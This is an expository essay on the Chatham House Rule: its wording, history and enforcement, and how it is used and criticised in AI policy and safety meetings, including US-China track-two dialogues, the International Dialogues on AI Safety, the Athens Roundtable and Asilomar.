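# The Chatham House Rule in AI policy and safety meetings

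## What the Chatham House Rule allows and forbids

The Chatham House Rule is a one-sentence convention for private meetings. People who attend may pass on what they heard, but they may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The Royal Institute of International Affairs, a policy institute in London, devised the rule in 1927. The institute is usually called Chatham House, after the building it occupies. Local councils, companies, armies and research organisations now use the rule, as do many of the people who meet to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. They often call it "Chatham House rules", although there is only one rule.

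Under the text Chatham House currently publishes, participants are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal a speaker's identity or affiliation, or those of anyone else who took part.

The rule doesn't limit when or for what purpose participants can use what they hear. They can quote a remark in an article, brief a minister on it, change a company's plans because of it or repeat it at the next meeting, all without anyone's approval.

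The rule forbids attribution, which means linking a statement to the person or organisation that made it. It covers organisations because an employer's name often gives a remark its weight, and in a small organisation that name may be enough to identify the speaker.

The ban on naming other participants protects people who attended but did not speak, because for some of them attendance is itself sensitive. It also protects the speakers, because anyone with a complete participant list can often work out by elimination who made a remark.

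"Reveal" is a broader word than "publish". Read strictly, the rule forbids a participant even from privately telling a colleague which official made a remark. Organisers do not always read it so strictly. *Rules of the discussion* (2022), a guide that the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote for a symposium on cybersecurity and data protection, explains the rule as a ban on publicly linking remarks to people.

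### The 1992 wording and the current one

Chatham House revised the rule in 1992 and again in 2002, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The 1992 version appears in a printout of the institute's website from about 2001, which a New Zealand regional council attached to one of its reports. On that page, Chatham House gave the permission and the two bans in nearly the words it uses now, but also barred participants from mentioning that they had received the information at a meeting of the Institute. The current text has no such clause. Chatham House presumably removed it in 2002, the only revision on record after the printout.

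Under the 1992 wording, a participant could report that some officials doubted a treaty would hold, but not that the doubts had come up at a Chatham House meeting in May, so readers couldn't tell whether the claim came from a serious discussion or from gossip. Under the current wording, the participant can name the meeting, and hosts can publish a readout (a summary that usually leaves out who said what) under the meeting's own title. Speakers lose a little protection, since a date and a place help outsiders guess who was there.

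The older wording is still in use. ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule*, a page from an Estonian defence think tank, adapts the rule for any organisation's meetings and forbids participants to disclose that the information came from that meeting. Two hosts can therefore announce "the Chatham House Rule" and mean slightly different things, so participants have good reason to ask for the text.

The rule turns 100 in 2027. In Chatham House's *Annual review 2025/26* (2026), its director, Bronwen Maddox, promised members that they would hear a lot about it over the coming year.

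### On the record, off the record and common misreadings

Chatham House's *Code of conduct* defines three ways to run a meeting. On the record, a listener can use the information without caveats and quote the source by name. Under the Chatham House Rule, a listener can use the information but must leave out names and affiliations. Off the record, a listener cannot use the information for publication. The institute holds meetings on the record by default and goes off the record only when it considers the rule too weak.

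Many people confuse the rule with the strictest of these settings. A writer in The Cove first heard the phrase on an army course, where a friend said it meant "not to leave this room". The friend was wrong, though the writer remembers the session as one of the best on the course because everyone spoke freely. *Off the record or not?* (Marshall, 2024) describes the same error among people who run marketing and events for financial companies, who have picked up the idea "by osmosis" that the rule means off the record. Neither source gives figures, and The Cove mentions research on the confusion without citing any, so there are only impressions of how common the mistake is. The institute's older explanation may have encouraged it, since the page from about 2001 described a meeting under the rule as "strictly private".

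Wrongly believing that nothing may leave the room is riskier for speakers than for listeners. A listener who believes this merely stays silent, but a speaker may disclose something that everyone present is free to publish. Marshall's example is an executive who announces that, since the rule applies, he can admit that his software company has been discounting its prices. Listeners can now use that information, and its likely source is obvious because few other people could have known it. Marshall concedes that Chatham House's definition may eventually not matter much if nearly everyone in an industry takes the phrase to mean "off the record". Until then, he thinks, the confusion gives speakers a false sense of security.

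Sharing the participant list can be a problem even if nobody matches names to remarks. *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a handout that the Ammonia Energy Association, a trade body, prepared for its annual conference, includes Chatham House's standard answers. They say that the list should not circulate beyond the people taking part. The answer on naming participants without attributing remarks to them is looser and is based on the spirit of the rule. Hosts sometimes have to name speakers to advertise a meeting, and the rule is more about what people pass on afterwards, when nobody should do anything that identifies, "explicitly or implicitly", who said what.

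Those two answers are in some tension. Taken literally, the rule protects the identity of every participant, including speakers named on the poster. The ICRC dealt with this by separating attendance from remarks. Its plenary panellists' participation was a matter of public record, but the rule still covered what they said in the discussion. That seems the only workable reading for a conference with a printed programme. Other hosts avoid the problem by circulating less information. *Chatham House Rule*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), describes limiting the emailing of speaker lists and agendas so that nobody can forward them.

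Guidance on the rule usually allows posting on social media. According to The Cove, a participant may post during the meeting if the post reports only what people said and does not identify the speaker, the speaker's affiliation or anyone else present. The ICRC encouraged posting and provided a hashtag. Participants could share photographs of the slides and the venue, but no person should appear in a picture without giving explicit consent. The ICRC also let participants attribute a quotation if the speaker explicitly agreed. The rule's text does not contain this exception, but the exception fits the rule's purpose because the protection exists for the speaker's benefit.

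### How Chatham House applies and enforces the rule

Chatham House uses the rule at only a small proportion of its meetings, according to the code of conduct. Yet in its *Annual review* (2025), the institute credits "many expert gatherings" under the rule with letting its staff engage with policymakers. Both statements can be true, because the institute held more than 300 private and public events in the year to mid-2026, and a small share of those could still be a few dozen meetings. They are probably the smaller ones. The page from about 2001 described the rule as unusual at large general meetings and more common at small ones, where people discussed unfinished work or politically sensitive subjects. Recent examples fit that description, including a discussion of the war with Iran and American energy strategy and a series of meetings of the institute's China Economics Forum.

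Under the code, the rule suits meetings where people may feel constrained by a perceived allegiance to an employer, a party, a government or an ideology. It does not suit routine internal meetings, or events that amount to a press conference, where everyone has agreed to publicity. The rule also does not override competition law, which matters when rival companies meet.

Hosts at Chatham House have to make clear whether the rule covers all or only part of a meeting. They should tell participants at the outset and put the agreement in writing. Because some participants may not know the rule, hosts read it out in full or send it round beforehand. Any participant may ask at any point whether it applies. These simple steps would prevent most of the misunderstandings above.

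The rule's text gives it no legal force. Chatham House wrote on its older page that where an organisation has no sanctions, the rule depends on people seeing it as "morally binding". Chatham House's own sanctions come from its power over membership and invitations. Members accept its *Terms and conditions*, under which it may end a membership immediately if the member breaks the rule. Non-members who break the rule are not welcome back. In the version of the code that took effect in September 2024, Chatham House (2024) warned members and guests that a breach could mean exclusion from future events.

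At least two senior managers review a complaint, normally within two weeks. They can settle it with an apology or a warning letter, or ask the chief executive to suspend or expel the member. An expelled member has 21 working days to appeal.

None of this applies to meetings that other organisations host, and the institute disclaims responsibility for breaches there. The penalty depends on the host, and a participant who breaks the Rule usually risks losing the next invitation and some people's trust. Some hosts cannot exclude people. The Cove points out that the Australian Army cannot exclude soldiers from its promotion courses, because attendance is compulsory.

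### A worked example

In this invented example, ten people attend a workshop under the rule: one researcher from each of three AI companies, three academics, two civil servants, a journalist and the host. The researcher from Company A says her team skipped a planned safety test on its latest model because the launch had been brought forward. The journalist wants to write about it. On a plain reading of the current text, her options look like this.

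| What the journalist might write | Within the rule? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At a workshop this month, a participant said that an AI company had launched a model without a planned safety test. | Yes | The sentence reports the information and points to nobody. |
| A researcher at an AI company said that her team had skipped a safety test. | Doubtful | Anyone who knows the participant list is down to three people, and the pronoun may settle it. |
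| Company A skipped a safety test, a workshop heard. | No | Company A had one employee in the room, so its name gives away her affiliation and probably her identity. |
| An academic who attended confirmed the remark. | Doubtful | The sentence names nobody, but it narrows down a second participant. |

The public would most want to read the third sentence. The company's name is information the journalist received, which the rule lets her use, but it is also the speaker's affiliation, which the rule forbids her to reveal. The ban has to take precedence, because otherwise the rule would not protect anyone who talks about her own employer. If one of the academics had said that he had heard of a skipped test at Company A, the company's name would have been part of the content rather than the speaker's affiliation. The journalist could then print it more safely, though readers who knew that someone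 from Company A had attended might blame the wrong person.

Smaller details can identify the researcher too, such as the name of the test (if only one company runs it), the month of the launch, a distinctive turn of phrase, or a photograph of the table. Details can also add up across several people's posts. If one participant mentions that three company researchers came and another that the speaker had just finished a launch, an outsider could combine the two to identify the speaker, even though both participants may believe they kept the rule.

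The civil servants can use the remark without publishing anything. They could not ask only Company A about the skipped test, because the company would know that its own researcher had talked. Instead, they could put the same question to all three companies, or to every developer in the country, without mentioning the workshop. The journalist can also ask the researcher afterwards whether she agrees to be quoted.

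If the host had declared the meeting off the record, none of the sentences in the table would be allowed, including the first. Chatham House's definition of "off the record" rules out publication but does not address private use, so whether the civil servants could still send their question to all the developers would depend on what the host and participants had agreed before anyone spoke.

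## The case for the rule in AI governance and track-two talks

Defenders of the rule think outsiders learn more from a frank discussion reported without names than from a guarded one reported with them. This belief rests on four claims about how people behave in meetings, some stronger than others.

An employee who speaks in public speaks for her employer, whether she means to or not. If a safety researcher at an AI company tells a conference that her firm tests its models too little, the headline will be about the firm, so she will probably repeat the company's position or keep quiet. Chatham House says the rule lets people speak as individuals and express views their organisations may not share. Researchers interviewed Jason Livingood, a vice-president at the American cable company Comcast, about an advisory group with strict confidentiality. He said he would be "in a lot of hot water professionally"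 if someone passed on his disagreements with Comcast.

The rule also makes it easier to suggest an idea and then drop it. On the record, a half-formed suggestion is treated as a position, and abandoning it looks like weakness. Under the rule, a civil servant can propose a cap on the size of AI training runs, hear a good objection and give the idea up, and nobody may report that she changed her mind. Rivals have the most to gain from this, because otherwise each side can treat the other's suggestion as a concession and hold them to it.

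Defenders also hope that people will judge an idea apart from whoever proposed it. Keith Burnett, Chatham House's director of communications at the time, told the same researchers that the rule frees people to feel that "the ideas are more important than the individuals sharing them". This can be only partly true inside the room, where everyone can see who is talking. The claim is stronger after the meeting. A ministry can receive a plan for inspecting data centres without first learning that it came from a foreign professor or a company with a commercial interest, though it might have good reason to want to know about the company.

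The last argument for the rule is that it helps strangers trust each other. Many people at an international meeting have never met and don't know how discreet the others are. When the host reads out the rule, everyone learns what the others have agreed to and can guess what will happen to their own remarks. Because the participants depend on each other to keep the agreement, they all have a reason to object if somebody breaks it. Newcomers can join in quickly because the rule is only one sentence long.

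Full confidentiality would also provide all these benefits, but the rule lets participants share the substance of a meeting while still giving speakers much of the same protection. The discussion can then inform a report, a law or a company's plans.

### Interviews at three institutions

Livingood and Burnett were speaking to privacy scholars who wrote a book chapter on how Chatham House, the Gordon Research Conferences and the Broadband Internet Technical Advisory Group (BITAG) use confidentiality to produce knowledge.

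The Gordon conferences began in 1931 and now draw more than 30,000 scientists a year to about 300 small meetings, often in secluded places. Participants may not record, photograph or publish anything they see there without the presenter's written permission. The organisers want scientists to show unfinished work without fear that a rival will publish it first. Amanda Grannas, a chemist at Villanova University, said she presented early data at Gordon conferences but would not do so at the American Chemical Society's national meeting, which 12,000 to 15,000 people attend.

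BITAG brings engineers from competing companies together to write public reports on how the internet works. Everything they say while drafting is confidential, though they may share most of it with colleagues who also agree to keep it confidential.

The scholars conclude that confidentiality helps groups produce knowledge as well as hide it. When the rule is clear, people know what to expect and trust each other more, so they share rough ideas and awkward opinions. Enforcement is mostly social. A Gordon participant who leaks can lose future invitations, and Livingood thought an engineer who broke BITAG's rules would lose his professional reputation.

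This account of why such rules might work is plausible, but interviews with leaders and participants cannot measure the effect. The scholars acknowledge that their evidence is limited and suggest surveying people who attend meetings under these rules. Nobody in the study watched the same group discuss the same subject with and without a rule. Grannas's comparison comes closest, but the two kinds of meeting also differ in size, setting and who is invited, any of which might explain her caution. The people interviewed also had reasons to think well of institutions they ran or kept returning to.

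The study provides less evidence for the Chatham House Rule in particular than it first appears to. The Gordon conferences and BITAG both impose stricter confidentiality, so their experience is of little help in judging whether hiding names alone is enough. The Chatham House case relies on Burnett's interview and the institute's own guidance.

### Why the rule suits track-two talks

Track-two dialogue means unofficial talks between people from rival countries who do not represent their governments. Many are former officials, and others come from universities, think tanks or companies. They may know serving officials well. Diplomats call talks between governments "track one" and meetings where officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts "track 1.5".

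All four of the defenders' claims apply especially strongly to AI governance and track-two talks. R. David Edelman, a former American official, takes part in talks on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore where policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome and can adopt an idea or walk away from it. Officials also rarely have time for a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study, so they rely on outsiders to do some of the thinking.

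A Chinese or American AI expert who makes a friendly remark about the other country's position could face consequences at home. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat, said that AI is one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss because both fear being held back and having AI used against them. Washington had just accused Chinese companies of copying American models, while Beijing was attacking American restrictions on chip exports.

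Beran also gave the best example of a government using these talks to test an idea. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, and her colleagues used track-two dialogues to explore how military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then took the results back to formal negotiations. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023. Her account carries some weight because she was involved on the government's side. But it doesn't show that the military talks would have stayed suspended without the track-two dialogues, and she did not say what confidentiality rule those dialogues used.

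### The 2023 guidance for organisers

The most detailed advice on running such talks about AI safety is in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit that year. The paper focuses on meetings where mainly technical experts, including people from American and Chinese institutions, discuss catastrophic risks from AI systems that do not do what their makers intend.

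Little research existed on such meetings, so they pieced their advice together from three sources:

- **Past events.** They looked at the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957; the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA; and a series of workshops on AI ethics between Eastern and Western countries that began in 2019.
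- **Handbooks on track-two diplomacy.** Experienced practitioners wrote these, but mainly about ending violent conflicts.
- **Their own experience.** They specialised in AI governance and international relations or China, though they had done little work on safety dialogues themselves.

They acknowledged weaknesses in all three and told organisers to depart from the advice where the reasons for it did not apply. Pugwash is probably the closest match, and its organising committee thought confidentiality essential to the conferences' success, though the committee was judging conferences it had run itself.

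Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers adopt the rule's ban on attribution, which they expect to make people speak more freely. The ban might also keep a good safety proposal from becoming controversial because of where it came from.

They are much less sure about hiding the participant list from the public. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and stops one controversial guest from damaging everyone else's reputation. But people who attend openly may gain credibility, which can give them more influence afterwards. As a compromise, they suggest naming only the participants who would benefit and announcing that the list is incomplete. The rule's text protects every participant, so an organiser who takes this advice must either get the consent of the people named or tell everyone beforehand that a modified rule applies.

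They did not think it possible or desirable to hide the names from governments. This limits how much the rule can protect a Chinese researcher who worries mainly about her own government rather than the press. They also expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average, and thought this might restrict what they could say. A promise not to attribute remarks does not remove that restriction if officials will learn who attended and can ask them what they said.

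The paper also suggests that organisers consider publishing a readout, a public summary of the meeting. American and Chinese developers might each neglect safety because they assume the other side will do the same. A readout showing that experts in both countries have the same worries could weaken that assumption. It could also direct money and researchers towards questions the meeting left open. A readout without names attracts less attention, so the paper suggests describing the kinds of people who attended or naming a few of them.

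The guidance warns that confidentiality may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways". It says confidentiality would probably do more good than harm in the unofficial meetings it was written for, but might do more harm than good elsewhere, above all in meetings between governments. This distinction makes sense because officials, unlike a professor speaking for herself, can commit a country to something, so citizens have a stronger claim to know what they said.

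### AI talks in 2025 and 2026

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has counted 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West.

Track-two talks continued while official contact stalled. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial exchange at about the same time that went deeper. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Two years passed before Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks, according to *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) from CISS, a Tsinghua research centre. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that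 their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk.

By then the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had run for seven years. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, took part in several other track-two discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026 and called them "very substantive". She told NPR that people could discuss sensitive issues more candidly and felt no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

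Other hosts publish a consensus. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of talks in Beijing that October on semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. The hosts described the discussions as off the record, but they issued joint recommendations and listed both delegations. Participants evidently wanted only the discussions themselves kept private.

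The talks' effects are harder to establish. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in dialogues on military AI, says "years of quiet dialogue" made possible the two presidents' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He may be right, but participants tend to rate their own meetings highly, and nobody can know whether the presidents would have agreed without the talks. Scott Kennedy, who works on similar talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, makes a more modest claim. He thinks they help each side understand the other's limits and can gain time, but need support from both governments and won't solve the largest problems on their own.

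Shanahan and Sacks were praising private talks in general, but the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which met in July 2026, is a recent AI dialogue that uses the rule itself. According to an editor's note to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the forum anonymises remarks because it follows the rule. Brookings published the briefing that participants received beforehand, so outsiders can at least see what the discussion started from.

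### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the best-known meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, are more public than most track-two talks. They began at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on the day the 2023 guidance appeared. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guidance, went on to co-found and lead the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series. Further meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

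Neither the series' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, nor Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) states a rule on attribution. It would be wrong, then, to cite the dialogues as an example of the Chatham House Rule, though their private sessions may well follow something like it.

The Beijing meeting shows how the format works. Scientists and governance experts spent the first day discussing technical research and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement recommending "red lines", things developers should never let AI systems do. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The published summary reports that officials were enthusiastic but does not name them or quote what anyone said in the debate.

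The signatories, by contrast, appear with their names and employers. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice. The statements are worth reading partly because of these affiliations. Publishing the names is compatible with private discussion, because signatories choose to endorse a finished text and nobody reveals which sentences they resisted. But participants lose some of the freedom Sacks values, since they have to decide whether to endorse a public position, and a missing signature may prompt speculation.

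Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and one of the founders, says that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as references when making policy. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes him but names no particular law or regulation. If he is right, signed documents had this influence, and an unsigned readout might not have had as much.

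### The Athens Roundtable

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law tried a different way of making private discussion public. About 140 people attended its seventh edition, in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, organised it with the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) names many of the speakers, who included a UN envoy, an Anthropic executive and a researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute. The morning consisted of plenary panels, and in the afternoon participants split into two closed sessions under the rule.

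The organisers transcribed both sessions, anonymised the contents and analysed them using a software platform called deliberAIde. They then published a report on each. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* covers a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries about how to detect and respond to serious AI failures. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* covers a discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries about which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit. Both sessions included people from national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies.

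These reports contain much more than the usual page of agreed conclusions. They present recommendations as ideas that "gathered notable support" rather than as a consensus, and they record disagreements. Some participants in the red-lines session wanted strict bans to protect children from certain AI systems, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's rights or keep them from learning to live with the technology. Several argued that industry's demand for quantifiable evidence might keep slow psychological harms from ever being addressed. Participants in the incidents session disagreed about whether rapid job losses from automation should count as an incident.

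Readers can follow these arguments without knowing who made them, but they cannot tell whether anyone from an AI company agreed with the complaint about industry. Such an admission would have been more convincing than the same complaint from a campaigner. "Notable support" is also hard to interpret without a vote or a count, since the organisers decided what qualified.

Transcription also increases the risk for speakers, because a recording keeps their exact words and a transcript makes them searchable, while handwritten notes lose most of what people say. Until someone removes the names, a leak would expose the whole discussion. If an outside company's software processes the transcript before then, the company may learn who said what, which a strict reading of the rule forbids unless the speakers have agreed. Before recording starts, hosts who copy this method should tell participants who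 will hold the recording, when the names will be removed and when the original will be deleted.

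## The case for using the rule less often or changing it

Some critics want hosts to use the rule less often because the public, reading about a private meeting afterwards, cannot tell who said what. Others go to these meetings themselves and mostly want to rewrite the rule because they find it hard to obey, especially the ban on revealing who attended.

### What outsiders cannot check

Suppose a newspaper reports that an unnamed participant at a private workshop expects AI to help someone build a biological weapon within two years. Readers cannot ask her how she arrived at two years. They also don't know whether her company screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, in which case she might profit from the alarm. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, nobody can ask her why.

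Defenders of the rule have an answer to each complaint. A journalist who hears the forecast can call other experts and look for public evidence, and without the rule the speaker might not have made the forecast. Other people in the room often know whom she works for and can challenge her there. A large part of the rule's purpose is to let people be wrong without hearing about it for years.

These answers work better for arguments than for testimony. Readers can judge an argument for licensing AI developers without knowing who made it. But how much they should trust a forecast, or an account of what happened inside a company, depends largely on who gave it, and the rule bars participants from revealing that.

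Participants can also act on what they hear before outsiders can. Investors had that chance in 2015, when a European Central Bank official spoke at a private event. Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that this is true of any private meeting, and that stricter confidentiality would keep the information from outsiders for longer.

Bill Dutton, an internet scholar who once directed the Oxford Internet Institute, complains in *The Chatham House Rule Should be the Exception* (2018) that hosts use the rule out of habit, because it is traditional and lends the event "an aura of importance". He thinks many meetings under the rule involve nothing sensitive. Participants who misunderstand it keep quiet about things they were free to share. Dutton is still glad the rule exists for people who cannot speak publicly because of their jobs.

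Dutton also thinks the rule is outdated. Outsiders can contact a named source to confirm a remark or ask about it, and recordings and live blogs have made confidentiality hard to guarantee. He once chaired a meeting under the rule whose guests included Britain's Information Commissioner, the official responsible for privacy. When he asked his technical staff at the break how the recording was going, he learned that they were broadcasting the meeting on the web. He concluded that people should assume any meeting is public.

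He himself records meetings on substantive topics and tells everyone beforehand. He doesn't promise confidentiality, but he asks anyone he quotes to approve the quotation before he publishes it. If someone doesn't want a remark shared outside the meeting, he does his best to keep it private.

Defenders of the rule can accept much of this. Chatham House itself holds meetings on the record by default, so Dutton is in effect asking other hosts to copy the institute's practice as well as its rule. His point about leaks is weaker, because a rule can be worth having even if people sometimes break it, and the accidental webcast is mainly a reason to check the equipment. Letting speakers approve quotations also protects them less than it seems to, because the recording exists whether or not they approve anything. A civil servant who could never approve a quotation has good reason to say nothing.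 The method suits academics discussing net neutrality, Dutton's example, better than officials from rival countries.

### Policy advice from unnamed experts

The public has a stronger complaint when a private meeting produces advice for governments. On 10 and 11 December 2024, an international group of experts met at Peking University in Beijing to discuss the risks of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Castro (2024) announced the result in *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety*. He directs the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that ran the discussion and worked with participants on the text.

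The recommendations are broad. Governments should make the safety of open-source AI a formal area of international cooperation and avoid restricting joint research on it through policy or funding decisions. Countries should report AI incidents consistently, for transparency and accountability. Researchers should concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that open models add to what people could already do by other means.

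The Center for Data Innovation withheld the participants' names because the workshop used the rule, and added that participants might disagree with some or all of the statement. Readers therefore can't tell which experts support which recommendations, or how many of them worked for companies that release open models. Those affiliations matter for the advice on marginal risk, because counting only the added danger tends to favour open release.

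The Beijing statement was not unusual. A week earlier, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation brought more than 20 specialists to a closed workshop in Singapore on testing AI systems for safety. Concordia AI (2024) published a summary on much the same terms, attaching no names to contributions and warning that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

Readers of a statement from "international experts" are expected to give weight to expertise they cannot check. Hosts can keep the debate private and still ask for signatures on the text, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety have shown. If hardly anyone would sign, readers ought to know that too. The disclaimers are at least honest, and defenders would fairly say that readers can judge most of these proposals on their merits. Some researchers may also have found it easier to join an American think tank's discussion in Beijing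 if their names stayed out of the press release.

People have made similar complaints for decades about the Bilderberg Meeting, an annual gathering of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America that uses the rule. AI was on the published list of topics for the 2023 meeting in Lisbon, and the guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Critics object that politicians can spend several days with the heads of companies they may have to regulate, and that voters never learn what either side asked for.

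The organisers reply that guests attend as individuals and that the meeting passes no resolutions and issues no policy statements. They also publish the guest list, so a journalist can at least ask a minister what she discussed there. This reasonably answers the charge that the meeting secretly makes policy, but guests can still lobby without passing a resolution. The organisers also write no report, so outsiders know who attended but almost nothing of what they said.

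### Journalists at the Asilomar conference

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The organisers also invited 16 journalists. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), all 16 agreed to file nothing until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive, and any speaker could ask them to stop the tape, though none did. The journalists could use their own recorders to prepare their stories but not for broadcast.

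Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, recalled in a DNALC interview (*The media at Asilomar, Sydney Brenner*) that he alone voted to make the press at Asilomar switch off their recorders. He explained that Watergate was still on American minds and everybody worried about the appearance of a cover-up.

Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference, thought the journalists had made its conclusions more legitimate. He told Katja Grace, who wrote a 2015 case study of the conference, that the press had kept it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everybody else had to live with. Guest and colleagues cite Grace's study for his view in a note to their guidance on AI safety dialogues. Berg also recalled, in a passage that the biology blog Sandwalk (2007) quotes, that reporters had chronicled even the "bickering, bitter accusations, wavering views".

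Because the coverage named the speakers, readers learned more than that one participant had disagreed with another. Michael Rogers of *Rolling Stone* reported that James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, called for an end to the scientists' voluntary pause on some experiments. The biologist Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped launch it.

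Knowing who said something also helps readers spot self-interest. Grace notes that Berg, Watson and Singer had all seen scientists believe their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. So when someone says a type of experiment is safe, it matters whether they are running that type of experiment themselves.

A defender of the rule could cite the same exchange. Watson had changed his mind, and a national magazine reported that a colleague had challenged him about it. Other scientists might decide that it is safer not to change their minds, at least in front of reporters. The embargo reduced this problem a little, because people could argue for three and a half days without appearing in the next morning's paper.

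It is also unclear how much the openness increased trust. Berg thought it helped a lot, and Grace reports that the government never introduced federal regulations beyond the guidelines that grew out of the conference. But Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and draft laws before relations between biologists and the public recovered. Admitting journalists let the public see how the scientists decided but gave it no part in the decision. During the conference, an activist group called Science for the People sent the scientists an open letter insisting on public participation, but they never formally discussed it.

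Guest and colleagues suspect that the benefits of confidentiality usually outweigh Berg's point, but they advise organisers to consider his approach when a dialogue needs widespread legitimacy. That seems right, because scientists who propose safety rules for a whole field need more public acceptance than a dozen people trying out ideas do.

### Complaints from people who attend

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objects to the rule for practical reasons in *On the Chatham House Rule*. He published the post in 2018 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers and effective altruists. He had been to several events under the rule and found it "more annoying than useful", mostly because it bans revealing who attended. Many people he asked at these events didn't know about that ban.

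Garrabrant says he has many times broken the part of the rule that bars revealing who attended. Once, before he knew about that part, he forwarded an email about travel arrangements to his wife so that she would know where he was and what to pack. The organisers had sent it to all the participants with their addresses visible. At another event he received a printed schedule with the participant list at the back, wondered whether he had to shred it, and left it in his luggage. His wife found it there and began flicking through it, and she could have seen the names, though she did not.

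After the same event, Garrabrant told an acquaintance that "someone" had given a talk on an interesting subject. The acquaintance had seen that talk before and knew at once who the speaker was. Another time, a fellow participant emailed Garrabrant for advice on research projects, and he wanted to copy in someone with a suitable project. Because the email mentioned the event, he suggested that the participant add the person instead. The participant misunderstood and asked for his permission, and Garrabrant gave up and added the person himself. He admits he was being pedantic, but he wanted to show what following the rule literally involves.

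Garrabrant argues that attendance is much harder to hide than speech. If someone asks what a particular researcher said, a participant can decline to answer because of the rule, and the refusal reveals little. But people often ask each other "Do you know her?", and a participant who met her at a private event has no good reply. An honest answer may prompt the question of where they met, while citing the rule reveals that she was there. He thinks the ban on revealing attendance does active harm, because people who see everyone ignoring it take the ban on attribution less seriously too.

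He proposes making secrecy about attendance opt-in. Participants still could not attribute remarks, but they could reveal who else had attended unless that person had asked them not to. He expects at most a couple of people at any event to ask, and he concedes that the plan fails if many do. He would not make the ban on attribution opt-in, because perhaps half the participants would choose it and nobody could remember who had.

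In the replies on LessWrong, one reader blamed the organisers entirely. This reader thought they should explain the rule when they announce it and stop emailing the list of participants to everyone. Another thought Garrabrant was reading the rule far more strictly than anyone intended, and said they would not have cared if a participant's wife had glimpsed the names. Chatham House's guidance partly supports this view, since it appeals to the spirit of the rule.

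A third pointed out that the rule came from foreign policy, where it can matter a great deal that someone was never officially at a meeting. If people follow the rule only loosely, careful participants still have to watch what they say afterwards, but nobody can trust the others enough to speak freely during the meeting. This is the best argument against relying on the spirit of the rule, especially among strangers.

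Opt-in secrecy has its own problem, which another reader had noticed from experience. If someone usually says who attended a meeting but refuses once, her refusal reveals the answer. The other participants also have to know whose attendance to hide, so anyone who opts in has to tell everyone in the room that she has something to worry about. Garrabrant foresaw that people might not want to single themselves out. Under the original rule they don't have to, because everyone gets the same protection.

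Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, reviewed the post in December 2019. He had first taken it for a complaint about a technicality, but had come to see a wider problem in that agreements about secrecy are less simple than they sound. By then he often began conversations with 5 to 25 minutes on what each person could repeat, and he regularly declined information that came with strict conditions. He described a researcher who sat down to discuss secrecy with a friend of his and realised ten minutes later that secrecy prevented the researcher from explaining their own views. Pace thinks some things should stay secret, but he doesn't believe that announcing "Chatham House Rules" is enough to keep them secret.

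One reader with long experience of organisations that keep secrets replied that secrecy would slow AI safety researchers and their allies more than their rivals. That may be a good argument against hiding research, but another reader noted that the rule is only meant to hide identities.

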